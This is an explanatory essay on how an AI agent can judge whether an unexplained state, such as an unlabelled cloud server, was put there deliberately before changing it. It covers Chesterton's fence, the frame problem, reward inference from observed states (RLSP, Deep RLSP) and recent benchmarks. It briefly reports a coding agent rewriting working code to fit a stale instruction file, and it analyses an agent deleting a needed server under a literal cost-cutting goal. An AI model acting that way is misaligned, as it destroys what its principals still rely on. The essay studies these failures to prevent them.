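# Inferring why an existing state exists before an AI agent alters it

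## The problem of the unexplained state

AI agents are AI systems that act on a computer system over several steps rather than only answering in text. They now do a good deal of maintenance work, such as tidying code, changing settings and deleting what a company no longer uses. They often come across files, settings and running machines in an unexplained state, meaning that the agent has found no recorded reason for them. Before altering one, the agent needs some idea of whether anyone put it there on purpose and whether anything would break without it.

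Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its cloud bill, the monthly charge for the computers it rents from a provider. The agent finds a small, three-year-old server with no label or named owner, and nothing appears to call it. The agent can leave it running, ask someone about it, switch it off reversibly, or delete it. If the server is useless, leaving it running wastes $480 a year. Asking takes somebody's time, and the person who set the server up may have left the company. Switching it off could interrupt something important for an hour or a week, and deleting it could permanently destroy data.

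Companies already use software for this kind of work. In a 2026 survey by the software company Flexera, reported by TechInformed, 753 cloud users and decision-makers estimated that 29% of their spending on cloud infrastructure and platforms was wasted. In June 2026 AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced a preview of a cost-management agent that identifies idle cloud resources and can open tickets for staff. AWS recommends that customers start with read-only reports, then let software make changes that a person approves, then set rules for recurring changes, and only then allow what it calls "autonomy with boundaries".

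It is hard to establish that a server is idle. AWS classes a server as idle if its processor use peaks below 5% and its network traffic stays under 5 MB a day over a 14-day window. A job that runs one day a year has about a 4% chance of falling inside a random 14-day window. Some AWS idle checks use 32 days, which raises the chance to about 9%. So a server that prepares the year-end accounts will usually look the same as a server that does nothing. AWS advises customers to check with an application's owners, because metrics may not reveal seasonal traffic or scheduled jobs. It also advises them to tag every server with an owner or team, but the server in the example has no tag.

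Many quiet servers really are useless. In *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, Koomey and Taylor (2017) used monitoring data from 2014 and 2015 to estimate that about a quarter of physical servers showed no activity in six months at companies that had made no effort to remove them. The share was about 30% among virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). At four sites that supplied data in both years, the share of inactive physical servers fell from 34% to 8% after managers saw the figures. The data are old, and Koomey and Taylor do not report whether any of the removed machines were needed. Still, an agent that left every quiet server alone would probably leave many useless ones running.

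### Chesterton's fence

Engineers call the usual advice for this situation Chesterton's fence, after the English writer G. K. Chesterton. *Taking a Fence Down*, from the Society of G.K. Chesterton, traces it to "The Drift from Domesticity", a chapter of his 1929 book *The Thing*. Chesterton was defending the family against social reformers, and asked readers to imagine a fence or gate across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants it gone. A more intelligent reformer replies, "I certainly won't let you clear it away", and sends the first one off to think. Once the first reformer can explain its use, the second "may allow you to destroy it".

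Popular versions tend to lose that last step. The Society of G.K. Chesterton also discusses a slogan that John F. Kennedy copied into a notebook in 1945 and ascribed to Chesterton, which only warns against taking down a fence before knowing why it was put up. *Chesterton's fence*, an entry by Zarncke and Bloom on a forum for AI alignment researchers, similarly rules out reform until one understands the reasoning behind the existing state of affairs. Both summarise the prohibition fairly, but they make it easy to mistake the principle for a defence of whatever exists. Chesterton's condition is that the reformer know why the fence is there. A reformer who has learned its history may conclude that its purposes were bad, that they have become bad, or that the fence no longer serves them, and any of these would be a respectable ground for removing it. Chesterton even thought that Joan of Arc,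 who knew why women wore skirts, was especially justified in not wearing one.

The principle assumes that there was a reason. "The gate or fence did not grow there", Chesterton writes; some person thought it would do somebody some good. This is nearly certain for a fence across a road but not for a cloud server, because things in software sometimes exist without anyone having intended them. Programs create servers, disks and settings automatically, nobody may ever have thought about a default value, and a test that crashes halfway can leave its machines running.

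Chesterton's principle also assumes that the reformer can find the reason for the fence. He has no advice for one who has thought hard, asked around and still doesn't know, so the fence must stay up for ever under a strict reading. That may be tolerable for one fence, but an agent may face hundreds of unlabelled resources, each with a monthly price. Keeping them can also give attackers a way in because, as Koomey and Taylor point out, abandoned servers are unlikely to have the latest security patches.

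Chesterton first asks the reformer to see "the use" of the fence, which sounds like a question about the present. He then asks how the fence arose and what it was meant to do, which is a question about the past. The two answers are the same for many fences, but they often differ in software.

### Four possibilities

A state is deliberate if somebody created or kept it for a reason, even if that reason no longer holds. That reason is the state's purpose. A state is accidental if nobody chose it. Something may or may not rely on either kind of state today, so there are four possibilities, and the unlabelled server could be any of them.

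| Possibility | What the server might be | What follows if the agent deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate and still needed | An engineer set it up to export the year-end accounts, and it still does | The next export fails |
| Deliberate but obsolete | An engineer set it up for a data transfer that finished two years ago | Nothing breaks and the bill falls |
| Accidental but relied upon | A crashed test left it running, and another team's script now fetches a file from it | The script fails, and nobody expected it to |
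| Accidental and idle | A crashed test left it running, and nothing uses it | Nothing breaks and the bill falls |

The same pattern occurs in things much smaller than servers, such as a single line of code. Suppose a programmer makes a program wait two seconds before each request to a payment company, because the company rejects requests that arrive faster. The line looks like waste to someone who doesn't know about the limit, but it is deliberate and still needed. If the payment company later drops its limit, the line becomes obsolete even though nobody has touched it.

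Rules for AI agents can become obsolete in this way too. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) logged the mistakes that AI agents made in one personal repository over six weeks and their fixes, many of which were new written rules or automatic checks. The study then replayed five old mistakes in copies of the repository, with and without the fix, three times each. Using a current model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the mistake did not happen even without the fix. In the fourth, the agent added a new set of task instructions and forgot to update the count of them elsewhere in the documentation. This mistake came back without its automatic check, and the check caught it in every run.

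One repository and three runs per condition can't establish how common obsolete rules are. But the logging policy required a reason for every fix, so the rules met Chesterton's condition about as well as any real system does. Even so, the recorded reasons did not show which rules were still needed, and finding out required a test.

Leaving an obsolete item in place can also cause harm, because an agent may still act on it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examined projects in which the instruction file for agents no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, the coding agent Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the outdated file. When the researchers restored the projects' original tests, the tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. A second agent, Claude Code, never rewrote existing code, and Codex CLI stopped doing so once the researchers added one sentence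 about the conflict between the file and the code.

Something can rely on a state that arose by accident. For example, a function might return a list of customers in alphabetical order only because of how the database stores them, with no guarantee that the order will stay the same. A second program prints letters from the list and matches them to a stack of alphabetically sorted envelopes. If a programmer speeds up the function and scrambles the order in the process, customers will get each other's letters. Asking the function's author why the order was alphabetical would not have helped, because there was no reason for it.

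A disk left behind after someone deletes its server is often there by accident and unused. AWS customers can set a rule that copies and then deletes disks that have been unattached for at least 32 days. The rule checks only for disuse, so it also catches disks that someone detached and kept on purpose. The copy is there so that the data on such disks can be recovered, but the data are restored to a new disk with a new identifier, so a script that looks for the old identifier will not find it.

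Evidence about purpose and evidence about dependence can't replace each other. A note reading "temporary, for the data transfer" is good evidence of why the server exists, but another team may have started using it since. Two weeks without traffic is some evidence that nothing depends on the server day to day, but very little evidence of what an engineer intended three years ago. A server can also move from one row of the table to another. If a billing script starts using the machine after the data transfer ends, the original purpose is gone but the machine is still needed. For the agent's decision, this case belongs with the accidental ones that something relies on, because nobody planned the reliance.

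### Why the instruction does not settle it

The company could have told the agent to cut the bill without disturbing the year-end accounts. But then it would also have had to mention payroll, the backups, the customer website and so on, including things that no single person in the company knows about.

In 1969, the artificial intelligence researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a version of this difficulty while trying to prove, in formal logic, that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone. They had to add a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They called this the frame problem. To reason about an action, one must state both what it changes and what stays the same.

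The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a red object in a house that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. One rule states that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another states that moving an object puts it in the new place. From these rules one can deduce that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One can close this gap by adding "frame axioms", such as a statement that moving an object does not change its colour. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N statements, so a system with 100 commands and 1,000 settings would need almost 100,000.

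Logicians addressed this problem by formalising the default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This took a good deal of work, because a default conclusion must be withdrawn when new facts contradict it, and classical logic never allows a new fact to cancel an old conclusion. The technical problem is now more or less solved.

A wider problem is how to tell which things an action might affect. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon is now wrong. Checking every fact after every movement would take far too long, but to check only the relevant ones, the robot must already know which they are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that one can't rule anything out in advance. In the same way, the agent can affect the other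 team's script by changing something else, without having thought about the script.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea from facts to wishes. In its example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. Alice wants the vase to stay whole but doesn't think to mention it, so a robot that follows her request literally breaks the vase. People who specify a task tend to describe what they want done and forget the much larger set of things they want left alone.

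The counterpart of the logicians' default here is to change nothing that the task does not require. This would save the vase. It helps much less with the cloud bill, where the task is to remove things and the agent is unsure only whether this server should be removed.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

Much of the research on this problem uses a standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process. Shah and colleagues use a version with five parts:

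- a set of states, each a complete description of how things are arranged at one moment;
- a set of actions open to the agent;
- transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s), which assigns each state a number for how good it is;
- a horizon, the number of steps before the process ends.

"Markov" means that the chance of the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the present state came about. A policy specifies, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each possible action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

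In Shah and colleagues' version, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state. For the cloud bill, let one feature be yearly spending in dollars and another be 1 if the year-end export works and 0 if it doesn't. The instruction to cut the bill gives spending a weight of −1 and doesn't mention the export, which therefore gets a weight of 0. Deleting the server then raises the reward by 480 whatever the server does. Suppose a working export is actually worth $5,000 to the company. If the server produces the export, deleting it loses the company $4,520 (5,000 − 480). An agent that maximises the specified reward will delete the server either way, because a feature with a weight of zero can't affect its choice.

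The agent may be wrong about the transition probabilities, which determine whether the export would fail without the server, or about the reward function, which represents how much anyone would mind. A hidden dependency is a gap in the agent's knowledge of the transition probabilities. The server's purpose is a fact about what somebody was trying to do three years ago, and a Markov decision process can run without it. But the purpose is useful evidence for an agent that doesn't know the true reward function, because people mostly build and keep things they want. This is why some researchers have tried to infer people's preferences from the state they left behind.

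## Inferring what people want from the state they left behind

People gradually arrange the places where they live and work to suit themselves. A robot that arrives later can therefore learn something about what they want by looking around, before anyone gives it an instruction. Shah and colleagues built their 2019 paper on this observation. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) illustrates it with a house of cards. Somebody must have put a lot of effort into stacking the cards, and people rarely do that for something they don't care about, so a visitor knows not to knock the house over.

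The visitor has to know how cards behave as well as see them. Someone who believed that dropped cards often land in that position would have no reason to be careful. Similarly, the unlabelled server in the cloud bill example is evidence of somebody's wishes only if it would probably never have been created, or would be gone by now, had nobody wanted it.

Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). RLSP estimates a person's reward function from a single state that their actions led to.

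### From a state to a reward function

RLSP is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning normally needs a record of what the person did at each step, but RLSP uses only the final state, so it has to account for everything the person might have done to get there.

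For this it needs a model of how someone with given wishes would act. A perfectly rational Alice would never break a vase she liked, but real people make mistakes. RLSP assumes that Alice is noisily rational (the technical term is Boltzmann-rational), which means that she usually takes the better action, and does so more reliably when more is at stake. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward she can expect from taking action a in state s, including what follows if she stays just as noisy. She then takes that action with probability

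π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions open to her. Two actions with equal totals are equally likely. If one total is 3 units higher than the other, she takes the better action about 95% of the time.

The next step is to ask how probable the observed state is for a given set of reward weights, written θ. Any one past consists of a starting state followed by a series of actions and their results, and its probability is

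p(past | θ) = p(start) × Π π(action | state, θ) × P(next state | state, action).

The symbol Π means that the two factors after it are multiplied together over all the steps. The robot saw none of these steps, so RLSP adds up the probabilities of every past that ends in the observed state s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), over all pasts that end in s₀.

It then looks for the weights that make this number as large as possible.

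Suppose Alice has crossed a room five times, each time going either through a vase or around it. For simplicity, assume that each crossing is a separate decision and that both routes are equally convenient. There are 32 possible pasts (2⁵), and the vase is intact only in the one where she went around it every time. If she is indifferent to the vase, she goes around it with probability 0.5, so an intact vase has a likelihood of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. If breaking it is 3 units worse for her than going around it, she goes around it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95, and the likelihood rises to about 0.78.

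The intact vase is therefore about 25 times as probable if Alice cares. An agent that started out 50% confident that she cares should now be 96% confident, and one that started at 10% should now be at about 74%. After a single crossing the ratio would have been only 1.9, so most of the evidence comes from Alice crossing repeatedly without breaking the vase.

Now suppose a worn carpet lies across both routes. Alice wears it down whichever way she goes, so both hypotheses predict the wear equally well, and it gives the agent no information about the vase. An untouched carpet can be more informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a place that people can reach by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have kept off it on purpose, and a robot can infer that it should too.

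More traces of past behavior, like wear in a carpet, don't help when two explanations would leave the same traces. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this for two possible worlds that would produce identical records but call for different actions. A method that uses only the records must behave the same way in both worlds, so in at least one of them it picks the right action no more than half the time, however long the records are. An experiment or a reliable statement from the person can tell the worlds apart. Similarly, if a server needed only at year-end and a server nobody needs produce identical logs until December, an agent can't distinguish them in June by reading more logs.

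### Finding the weights

A realistic reward function has many weights, and trying every combination would take too long. RLSP starts with a guess, works out which small change would make the observed state more probable, makes that change and repeats. The direction of the change is the gradient, which Shah and colleagues show to be a weighted average over simulated pasts:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(past | θ).

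Each past counts in proportion to its probability, given the observed state and the currently guessed weights. In a deterministic world, RLSP computes the gradient for one past by adding up each feature along that past and subtracting the total expected from an Alice with those weights. In a world with chance events, a further term corrects for luck.

In the vase example, let the feature be the number of crossings that go through the vase's spot. The only past consistent with an intact vase has a total of 0. An indifferent Alice would go through the spot 2.5 times on average, so the gradient is 0 − 2.5 = −2.5, and RLSP makes the weight more negative. At a weight of −3, the expected total is about 0.24, so the gradient is only about −0.24. It never reaches zero, because an intact vase is always slightly more probable if Alice cares slightly more.

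Without a prior, the estimate would grow forever. Shah and colleagues add one, a normal distribution that makes very large weights improbable. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, the estimated penalty for breaking the vase settles at about 1.2 units. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 2.1. So the intact vase is good evidence that Alice cares, but the estimate of how much she cares depends heavily on the prior. This matters when an agent has to weigh a possible loss against a saving of $480 a year.

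RLSP avoids listing every possible past by moving forward one step at a time and storing, for each state, the probability of being there and that state's share of the gradient. Shah and colleagues also tried a version that samples many sets of weights instead of finding the single best one. It was slower and noisier, and they did not pursue it. They suggest its output could show which weights are uncertain, so the robot could ask Alice about those.

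### Adding the instruction

The inferred reward can't guide the robot on its own. RLSP assumes that Alice's actions were aimed at what the robot now sees, so it usually rates the present state highest, and a robot that followed only this reward would do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the reward from Alice's instruction:

θ(final) = θ(Alice) + λ × θ(specified).

λ determines how much the instruction counts. The robot stays where it is if λ is too small and walks through the vase if it is too large. Shah and colleagues tuned this trade-off for every method they tested. Using the instruction as the centre of the prior worked about as well, though the simple sum was slightly more robust.

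Neither approach has a principled way to set the balance. Lindner, Shah and colleagues repeated these tests with a later algorithm in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021). They raised the weight on the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they had deliberately chosen instructions that led to bad behaviour, whereas an agent at work doesn't know whether its instructions will do so.

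### Tests in small grid worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in simulated rooms laid out as grids. Each test had a true reward, which the robot never saw, and an instruction that usually left out part of it. They compared RLSP with a robot that followed the instruction literally and with two side-effect penalties. The deviation penalty lowers the robot's reward for any change in the features of the state, and relative reachability lowers it for making other states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. In the results below, the methods that needed Alice's starting position were given it.

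| Test | Instruction only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Succeeds only if the penalty is small | Succeeds only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
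| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the first test, the room with the vase and the purple door, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked around the vase. RLSP also gave carpets a small positive weight because Alice's likely routes happened to cross them. It treated an incidental feature of her route as something she wanted, though the mistake was harmless here.

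The second test adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is and the penalty applied to every change in its position. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because a preference about the train's location did not help explain the observed state.

In the apples test, the robot gets no instruction. There are three apple trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples. With RLSP, the robot inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and kept picking them. Neither penalty led the robot to pick any, because a penalty can only discourage actions.

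In the batteries test, the train stops after ten steps without a new battery. There were two spare batteries at the start, and one is left. The instruction mentions both the purple door and the running train in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties treat using up a battery as damage. RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice had used a battery to keep the train running, and its robot did the same. It also inferred that Alice disliked having batteries around, since that would explain the missing one nearly as well.

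RLSP failed in the last room, where the robot's route passes through the vase and the robot broke it. The vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her destination, so its survival is no evidence that she was careful. Both penalties kept the robot from breaking the vase because they do not depend on what Alice did.

Shah and colleagues designed these rooms to show what RLSP can and can't do, and two of the five successes require the robot to do something useful that nobody asked for. The results are good evidence that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence that it would beat a penalty in a real house or company.

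#### Unknown starting points and wrong time spans

A robot would rarely know where Alice started, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with every starting state equally likely. RLSP still succeeded in every room where it had before. It gave broken vases a smaller weight, because in many of the possible pasts Alice had no chance to break one. The positive weight it had mistakenly given carpets almost vanished. RLSP now also succeeded with the far-away vase, because the wider range of pasts included ones in which Alice started at the purple door. Her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase, so finding it intact was evidence about her preferences.

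RLSP also needs the length of time Alice was acting as an input. When this was set too short, her goals became uncertain, since one or two actions are compatible with many goals. When it was set too long, RLSP still inferred what to avoid but became worse at inferring tasks. For example, if Alice had 100 steps and picked only two apples, she can't have wanted apples much. In the batteries room, assuming 100 steps implied that she had waited until the 98th to put in the battery, which hardly any reward function would explain. Even then, performance fell only to about the level of following the instruction alone.

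The creation date shows that the server is three years old, but the vase calculation depends on how many chances Alice had to break the vase. If somebody has reviewed the list of servers every month and kept this one, its survival is strong evidence that they wanted it, but if nobody has looked at the list since the server appeared, its survival is very little evidence of that.

### Running the simulation backwards

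RLSP stores numbers for every possible state, so it can't handle large worlds. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Deep RLSP, replaces the full sum over possible pasts with a sample. To generate each past, it works backwards from the observed state, alternating between two neural networks. One predicts which action the person took just before, and the other predicts what the state was before that action.

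Deep RLSP then simulates forward from the start of that past, using a simulated person who has the currently guessed reward. It subtracts the feature totals of the forward runs from those of the backward runs and uses the difference to update the weights. Suppose the vase is intact but the current guess is that the person likes breaking vases. The backward runs contain an intact vase because they must end with one, while the forward runs contain a broken vase, so the update lowers the reward for broken vases. Learning stops when the feature totals of the two sets of runs match.

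Deep RLSP also learns its own features, using a network that converts each state into 30 numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the original. The reward is still a weighted sum of these features. Lindner and colleagues did not let a network learn an arbitrary reward function, because a single state contains too little information. The network might fit the evidence perfectly by giving the observed state a reward of 1 and every other state 0, which would rule out every change.

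For their main tests, they used three bodies in a physics simulator: a pendulum to balance, a two-legged "cheetah" that runs, and a one-legged hopper. They first trained a policy on the true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs, including the speed of each joint. Deep RLSP inferred a reward from these states, and they trained a new policy on it. They compared Deep RLSP with GAIL, an established imitation method that received the actions as well as the states, and with AverageFeatures, a much simpler method that ignores the past and rewards the agent for resembling the observed states.

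| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP (1 / 10 / 50 states) | AverageFeatures (1 / 10 / 50) | GAIL (1 / 10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance pendulum | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Cheetah forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Cheetah backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
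| Hopper, run ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
| Hopper, fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

The scores are averages of only three runs and vary a lot. Deep RLSP's 303 on the pendulum has a standard error of 299, which is about what one success and two failures would produce. At running, it reached between 35% and 59% of the trained policy's score. Its hopper hopped but tended to fall forward, so its score depended heavily on how the test treated a fall.

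AverageFeatures reached 87% to 96% of the trained policy's score at running backwards, far ahead of Deep RLSP, even though it didn't consider how the observed states had come about. A cheetah in the middle of a run is moving fast, and a policy that keeps its speed high will keep it running. Simulating the past adds nothing when the present state shows the goal this plainly.

But AverageFeatures did badly in several of the grid worlds, where Deep RLSP matched the original algorithm once the researchers supplied the features by hand. In the batteries room, AverageFeatures concluded that the robot should not use up the remaining battery. An agent that tries only to keep things as they are will save that battery. To infer that it is meant for the train, the agent has to work out what happened to the other battery.

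The full algorithm, Deep RLSP, also learned two unusual skills, while AverageFeatures produced nothing like either. From a single state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, though the cheetah sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. It needed 50 states to closely reproduce a jumping gait, perhaps because a single mid-air state is compatible with many different movements. The researchers judged these results by watching videos, because their numerical measure of similarity was uninformative.

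All the observed states came from trained policies that pursued one goal competently, so they were much tidier than the states people leave behind. The backward simulation covered at most ten steps. Lindner and colleagues tried up to 30 and got worse results, probably because small errors in the backward model build up. They found the backward models hard to train, and they still needed an accurate simulator for the forward runs. When they replaced the simulator with a learned model, the resulting behaviour worked inside that model but not in the test environment.

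### The state as a choice

Jeon and colleagues offer another way to read the same evidence. They treat many kinds of human behaviour, including giving an instruction and switching a robot off, as a choice from a set of options. On this view, a person who has been acting in a room has implicitly chosen its present state from all the states it could have been in. The probability of state s for reward function r is

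P(s | r) = exp(β × R(s)) / Σ exp(β × R(s′)),

where R(s) is the average reward over all the pasts that end in s, β measures how rational the person is, and the sum runs over all possible end states. RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts, but this formula first averages their rewards and then compares the end states with one another.

Jeon and colleagues describe the two versions as almost the same, but they can give very different answers. In the vase example there are two end states, intact and broken. If Alice is indifferent, each gets a probability of 0.5, even though 31 of the 32 pasts lead to a broken vase. If breaking the vase lowers her reward by 3 units and β is 1, the intact vase gets 0.95. The likelihood ratio is then 1.9, compared with 25 under RLSP, and it cannot exceed 2 with only two end states. The formula treats Alice as picking the final state once, so five careful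 crossings count for no more than one. RLSP's larger figure is better if she made five separate decisions.

The choice model is more useful for combining evidence. If several observations are independent once the reward is fixed, the agent can multiply their likelihoods. A remark from Alice that is four times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't would raise RLSP's ratio from 25 to 100. The agent can also use the model to estimate which kind of feedback would be most informative to request next.

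Jeon and colleagues note that implicit options are risky because the agent has to guess them. For example, an agent might assume that a company chose to keep an old server rather than delete it. If nobody there knew the server existed, the company made no such choice, and the agent is treating an oversight as a preference.

### What the inference takes for granted

RLSP receives the true transition probabilities, which it needs to distinguish what people did from what would have happened anyway. If a program adds to a log file every night, an agent without that information may see a huge file and conclude that somebody wants it to be huge. Shah and colleagues point out that a robot can't learn the world's dynamics from one observed state, so it would have to learn them while acting and update its estimate of people's preferences as it went.

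RLSP also needs suitable features. It can infer that a feature is important even if the instruction left it out, which is how it saves the vase, but only if that feature is on its list. If the list includes the monthly bill and the number of servers but not the year-end export, RLSP may infer that the company likes having servers, which is false and would be a poor guide to which ones to keep.

Its model includes only one person, but a company's servers are the work of many people who limit one another, as Lindner and colleagues point out in general terms. An engineer may have wanted a large server and settled for a small one because of the finance department's budget. The small server was nobody's first choice, but an algorithm designed to infer one person's wishes will look for a single set of wishes that the small server satisfies.

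That author must also have had the time and skill to get what they wanted. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot can't tell from the mess how clean he would like the room to be. Long plans cause a similar problem, because the robot may arrive in the middle of one. A company halfway through moving its data will have two copies of everything, and an agent that takes this for the final state may infer that the company wants two copies permanently.

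People value some things that no one worked to produce. Shah and colleagues use the example of oxygen. People need it in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, and much of what they do works against it, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. The researchers consider this of limited relevance to household robots but potentially important for more capable systems. A cloud company can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If its provider has always kept a spare copy of every file without being asked, nothing in the company's own behaviour shows how badly it would miss the copies.

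The inferred reward can also conflict with Alice's new task, because she usually gives an instruction when she wants something to change, while the reward mostly favours leaving things alone. Shah and colleagues suggest separating her old task, such as walking to the black door, from the conditions she respected along the way, such as not breaking vases. The robot would keep the conditions and replace the task. To separate them, it might compare several people with different tasks, since the conditions should be common to all of them. Shah and colleagues also suggest that the robot point out the conflict to Alice and ask her about it.

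Even this separation may not be enough for the cloud bill, because the agent doesn't know whether the server belongs to an old task or is a condition that still matters. The inferred reward favours keeping the server because somebody kept it, while the instruction favours removing it because it costs money.

### Later work on unstated preferences

These algorithms date from 2019 to 2021. Researchers have since pursued the same aim with language models, which already have much general knowledge about objects and people. A language model can guess that Alice wants her vase whole without simulating her walks. But it bases that guess on what people generally want, which helps less with a server that one engineer set up for one company.

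Work on household robots remains the closest to RLSP's setting. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange objects online in kitchens, bathrooms and other spaces, six times each. They then tested how well different methods could put away further objects as a given person would, using that person's earlier arrangements, the current one, or both. Methods that used both did better than those that used only one. Their own system, which uses a language model, came closest to reproducing people's arrangements, and 108 online raters placed it in the top two for all three types of space.

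Repeated arrangements can show how flexible a preference is, which a single state can't. One person put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions, so someone who had seen only one arrangement might have thought the person firmly preferred that shelf. The researchers' system therefore records several acceptable places for an object. An agent that can look at earlier versions of a configuration could likewise notice which settings people changed freely and which they always restored.

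Other researchers have worked on the choice of features. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) describes people's arrangements with four general considerations: whether a place is practical, whether it suits the person's habits, whether it keeps related things together, and whether common sense would put the object there. Arrangements produced with weights taken from people's own answers agreed with human preferences. Four considerations are much easier to learn from a little evidence than a separate preference for every object, but the researchers still had to choose the four considerations.

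Inferring a preference is often harder than acting on one. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) tested this with 290 preferences about how a simulated robot should do household tasks. The strongest models planned some kinds of task almost without error when they were told the preference. They did much worse when they had to infer it from a few examples of past behaviour, and without the examples accuracy fell by more than a third. Having the model write down the inferred preference before acting helped. Even then, the instructions listed all the possible preferences, so the model did not have to come up with the right one itself.

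*AdaptArena* (2026) found an even larger gap among agents that carry out tasks on websites. Agents given the user's true preferences succeeded 82.92% of the time. When agents had to infer those preferences from records of the user's past behaviour, the best one succeeded 15.62% of the time. Some of these agents inferred the right preference but then failed to operate the website, so the gap doesn't measure inference alone.

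*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) drops the assumption that people already know how to get what they want, and considers a person who starts out acting badly and improves with practice. For several models of how the person learns, it either proves that an algorithm can recover the person's preferences to a guaranteed standard or shows that no such guarantee is possible. However, the algorithms observe the person learning, which an agent that arrives afterwards can't do.

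Agents that work on computers can often compensate for this by looking up more information. *AURA* (2026) describes a system in which a language model first estimates what a user might need beyond the literal question and then decides which hidden parts of the environment to inspect before it answers. RLSP, by contrast, uses only the state it receives.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks in which the user left out something important that the agent could find by exploring. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. Stronger models have appeared since, and they kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so we can infer little from the figure about how often agents fail in ordinary work. In one example, similar to the cloud bill, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free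 up space. Most people would take this to exclude active projects and files with no backup. To avoid deleting files with no backup, the agent has to check the backup service first.

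## Telling a deliberate state from an accidental one

Before working out what a company wants done with a server, an agent can ask whether anyone chose to have it. This is a smaller problem than the one RLSP addresses, because the agent doesn't have to infer a whole reward function. It only has to judge whether the server is deliberate or the result of a default, a crashed program or neglect.

The agent can compare them with a likelihood ratio:

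likelihood ratio = P(what the agent sees | someone wanted it) / P(what the agent sees | nobody chose it).

A likelihood ratio above 1 is evidence that the state is deliberate, and one below 1 is evidence that it is accidental. The agent updates its belief by multiplying this ratio by its prior odds, which are the prior probability that the state is deliberate divided by the prior probability that it is accidental.

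*The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) gives the example of a stack of rocks beside a forest trail. Hikers build such stacks to mark the way, and the stacks almost never form by chance, so the ratio is very high. The same stack would be weaker evidence at the foot of a cliff, where rocks often fall. The numerator is about the same in both places, but the denominator, the probability of the stack forming by accident, is larger under the cliff.

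An agent can go wrong by looking only at the bottom half of the ratio, the probability that the state would arise by accident. Suppose it finds a temporary file whose name is twenty random characters. A program is very unlikely to produce that exact name, but a person is even less likely to choose it. The ratio is therefore below 1, and the file is probably accidental.

### How people recognise other people's work

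Lopez-Brau tested whether people reason this way, using pictures of blocks in a cardboard box. Blocks could fall in through a hole in the top, and a person could reach in through an opening in the side. The 160 participants looked at 34 arrangements and rated how likely it was that someone had moved the blocks by hand. A computer model simulated dropping blocks through the hole 10,000 times and measured how closely the results resembled each picture. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

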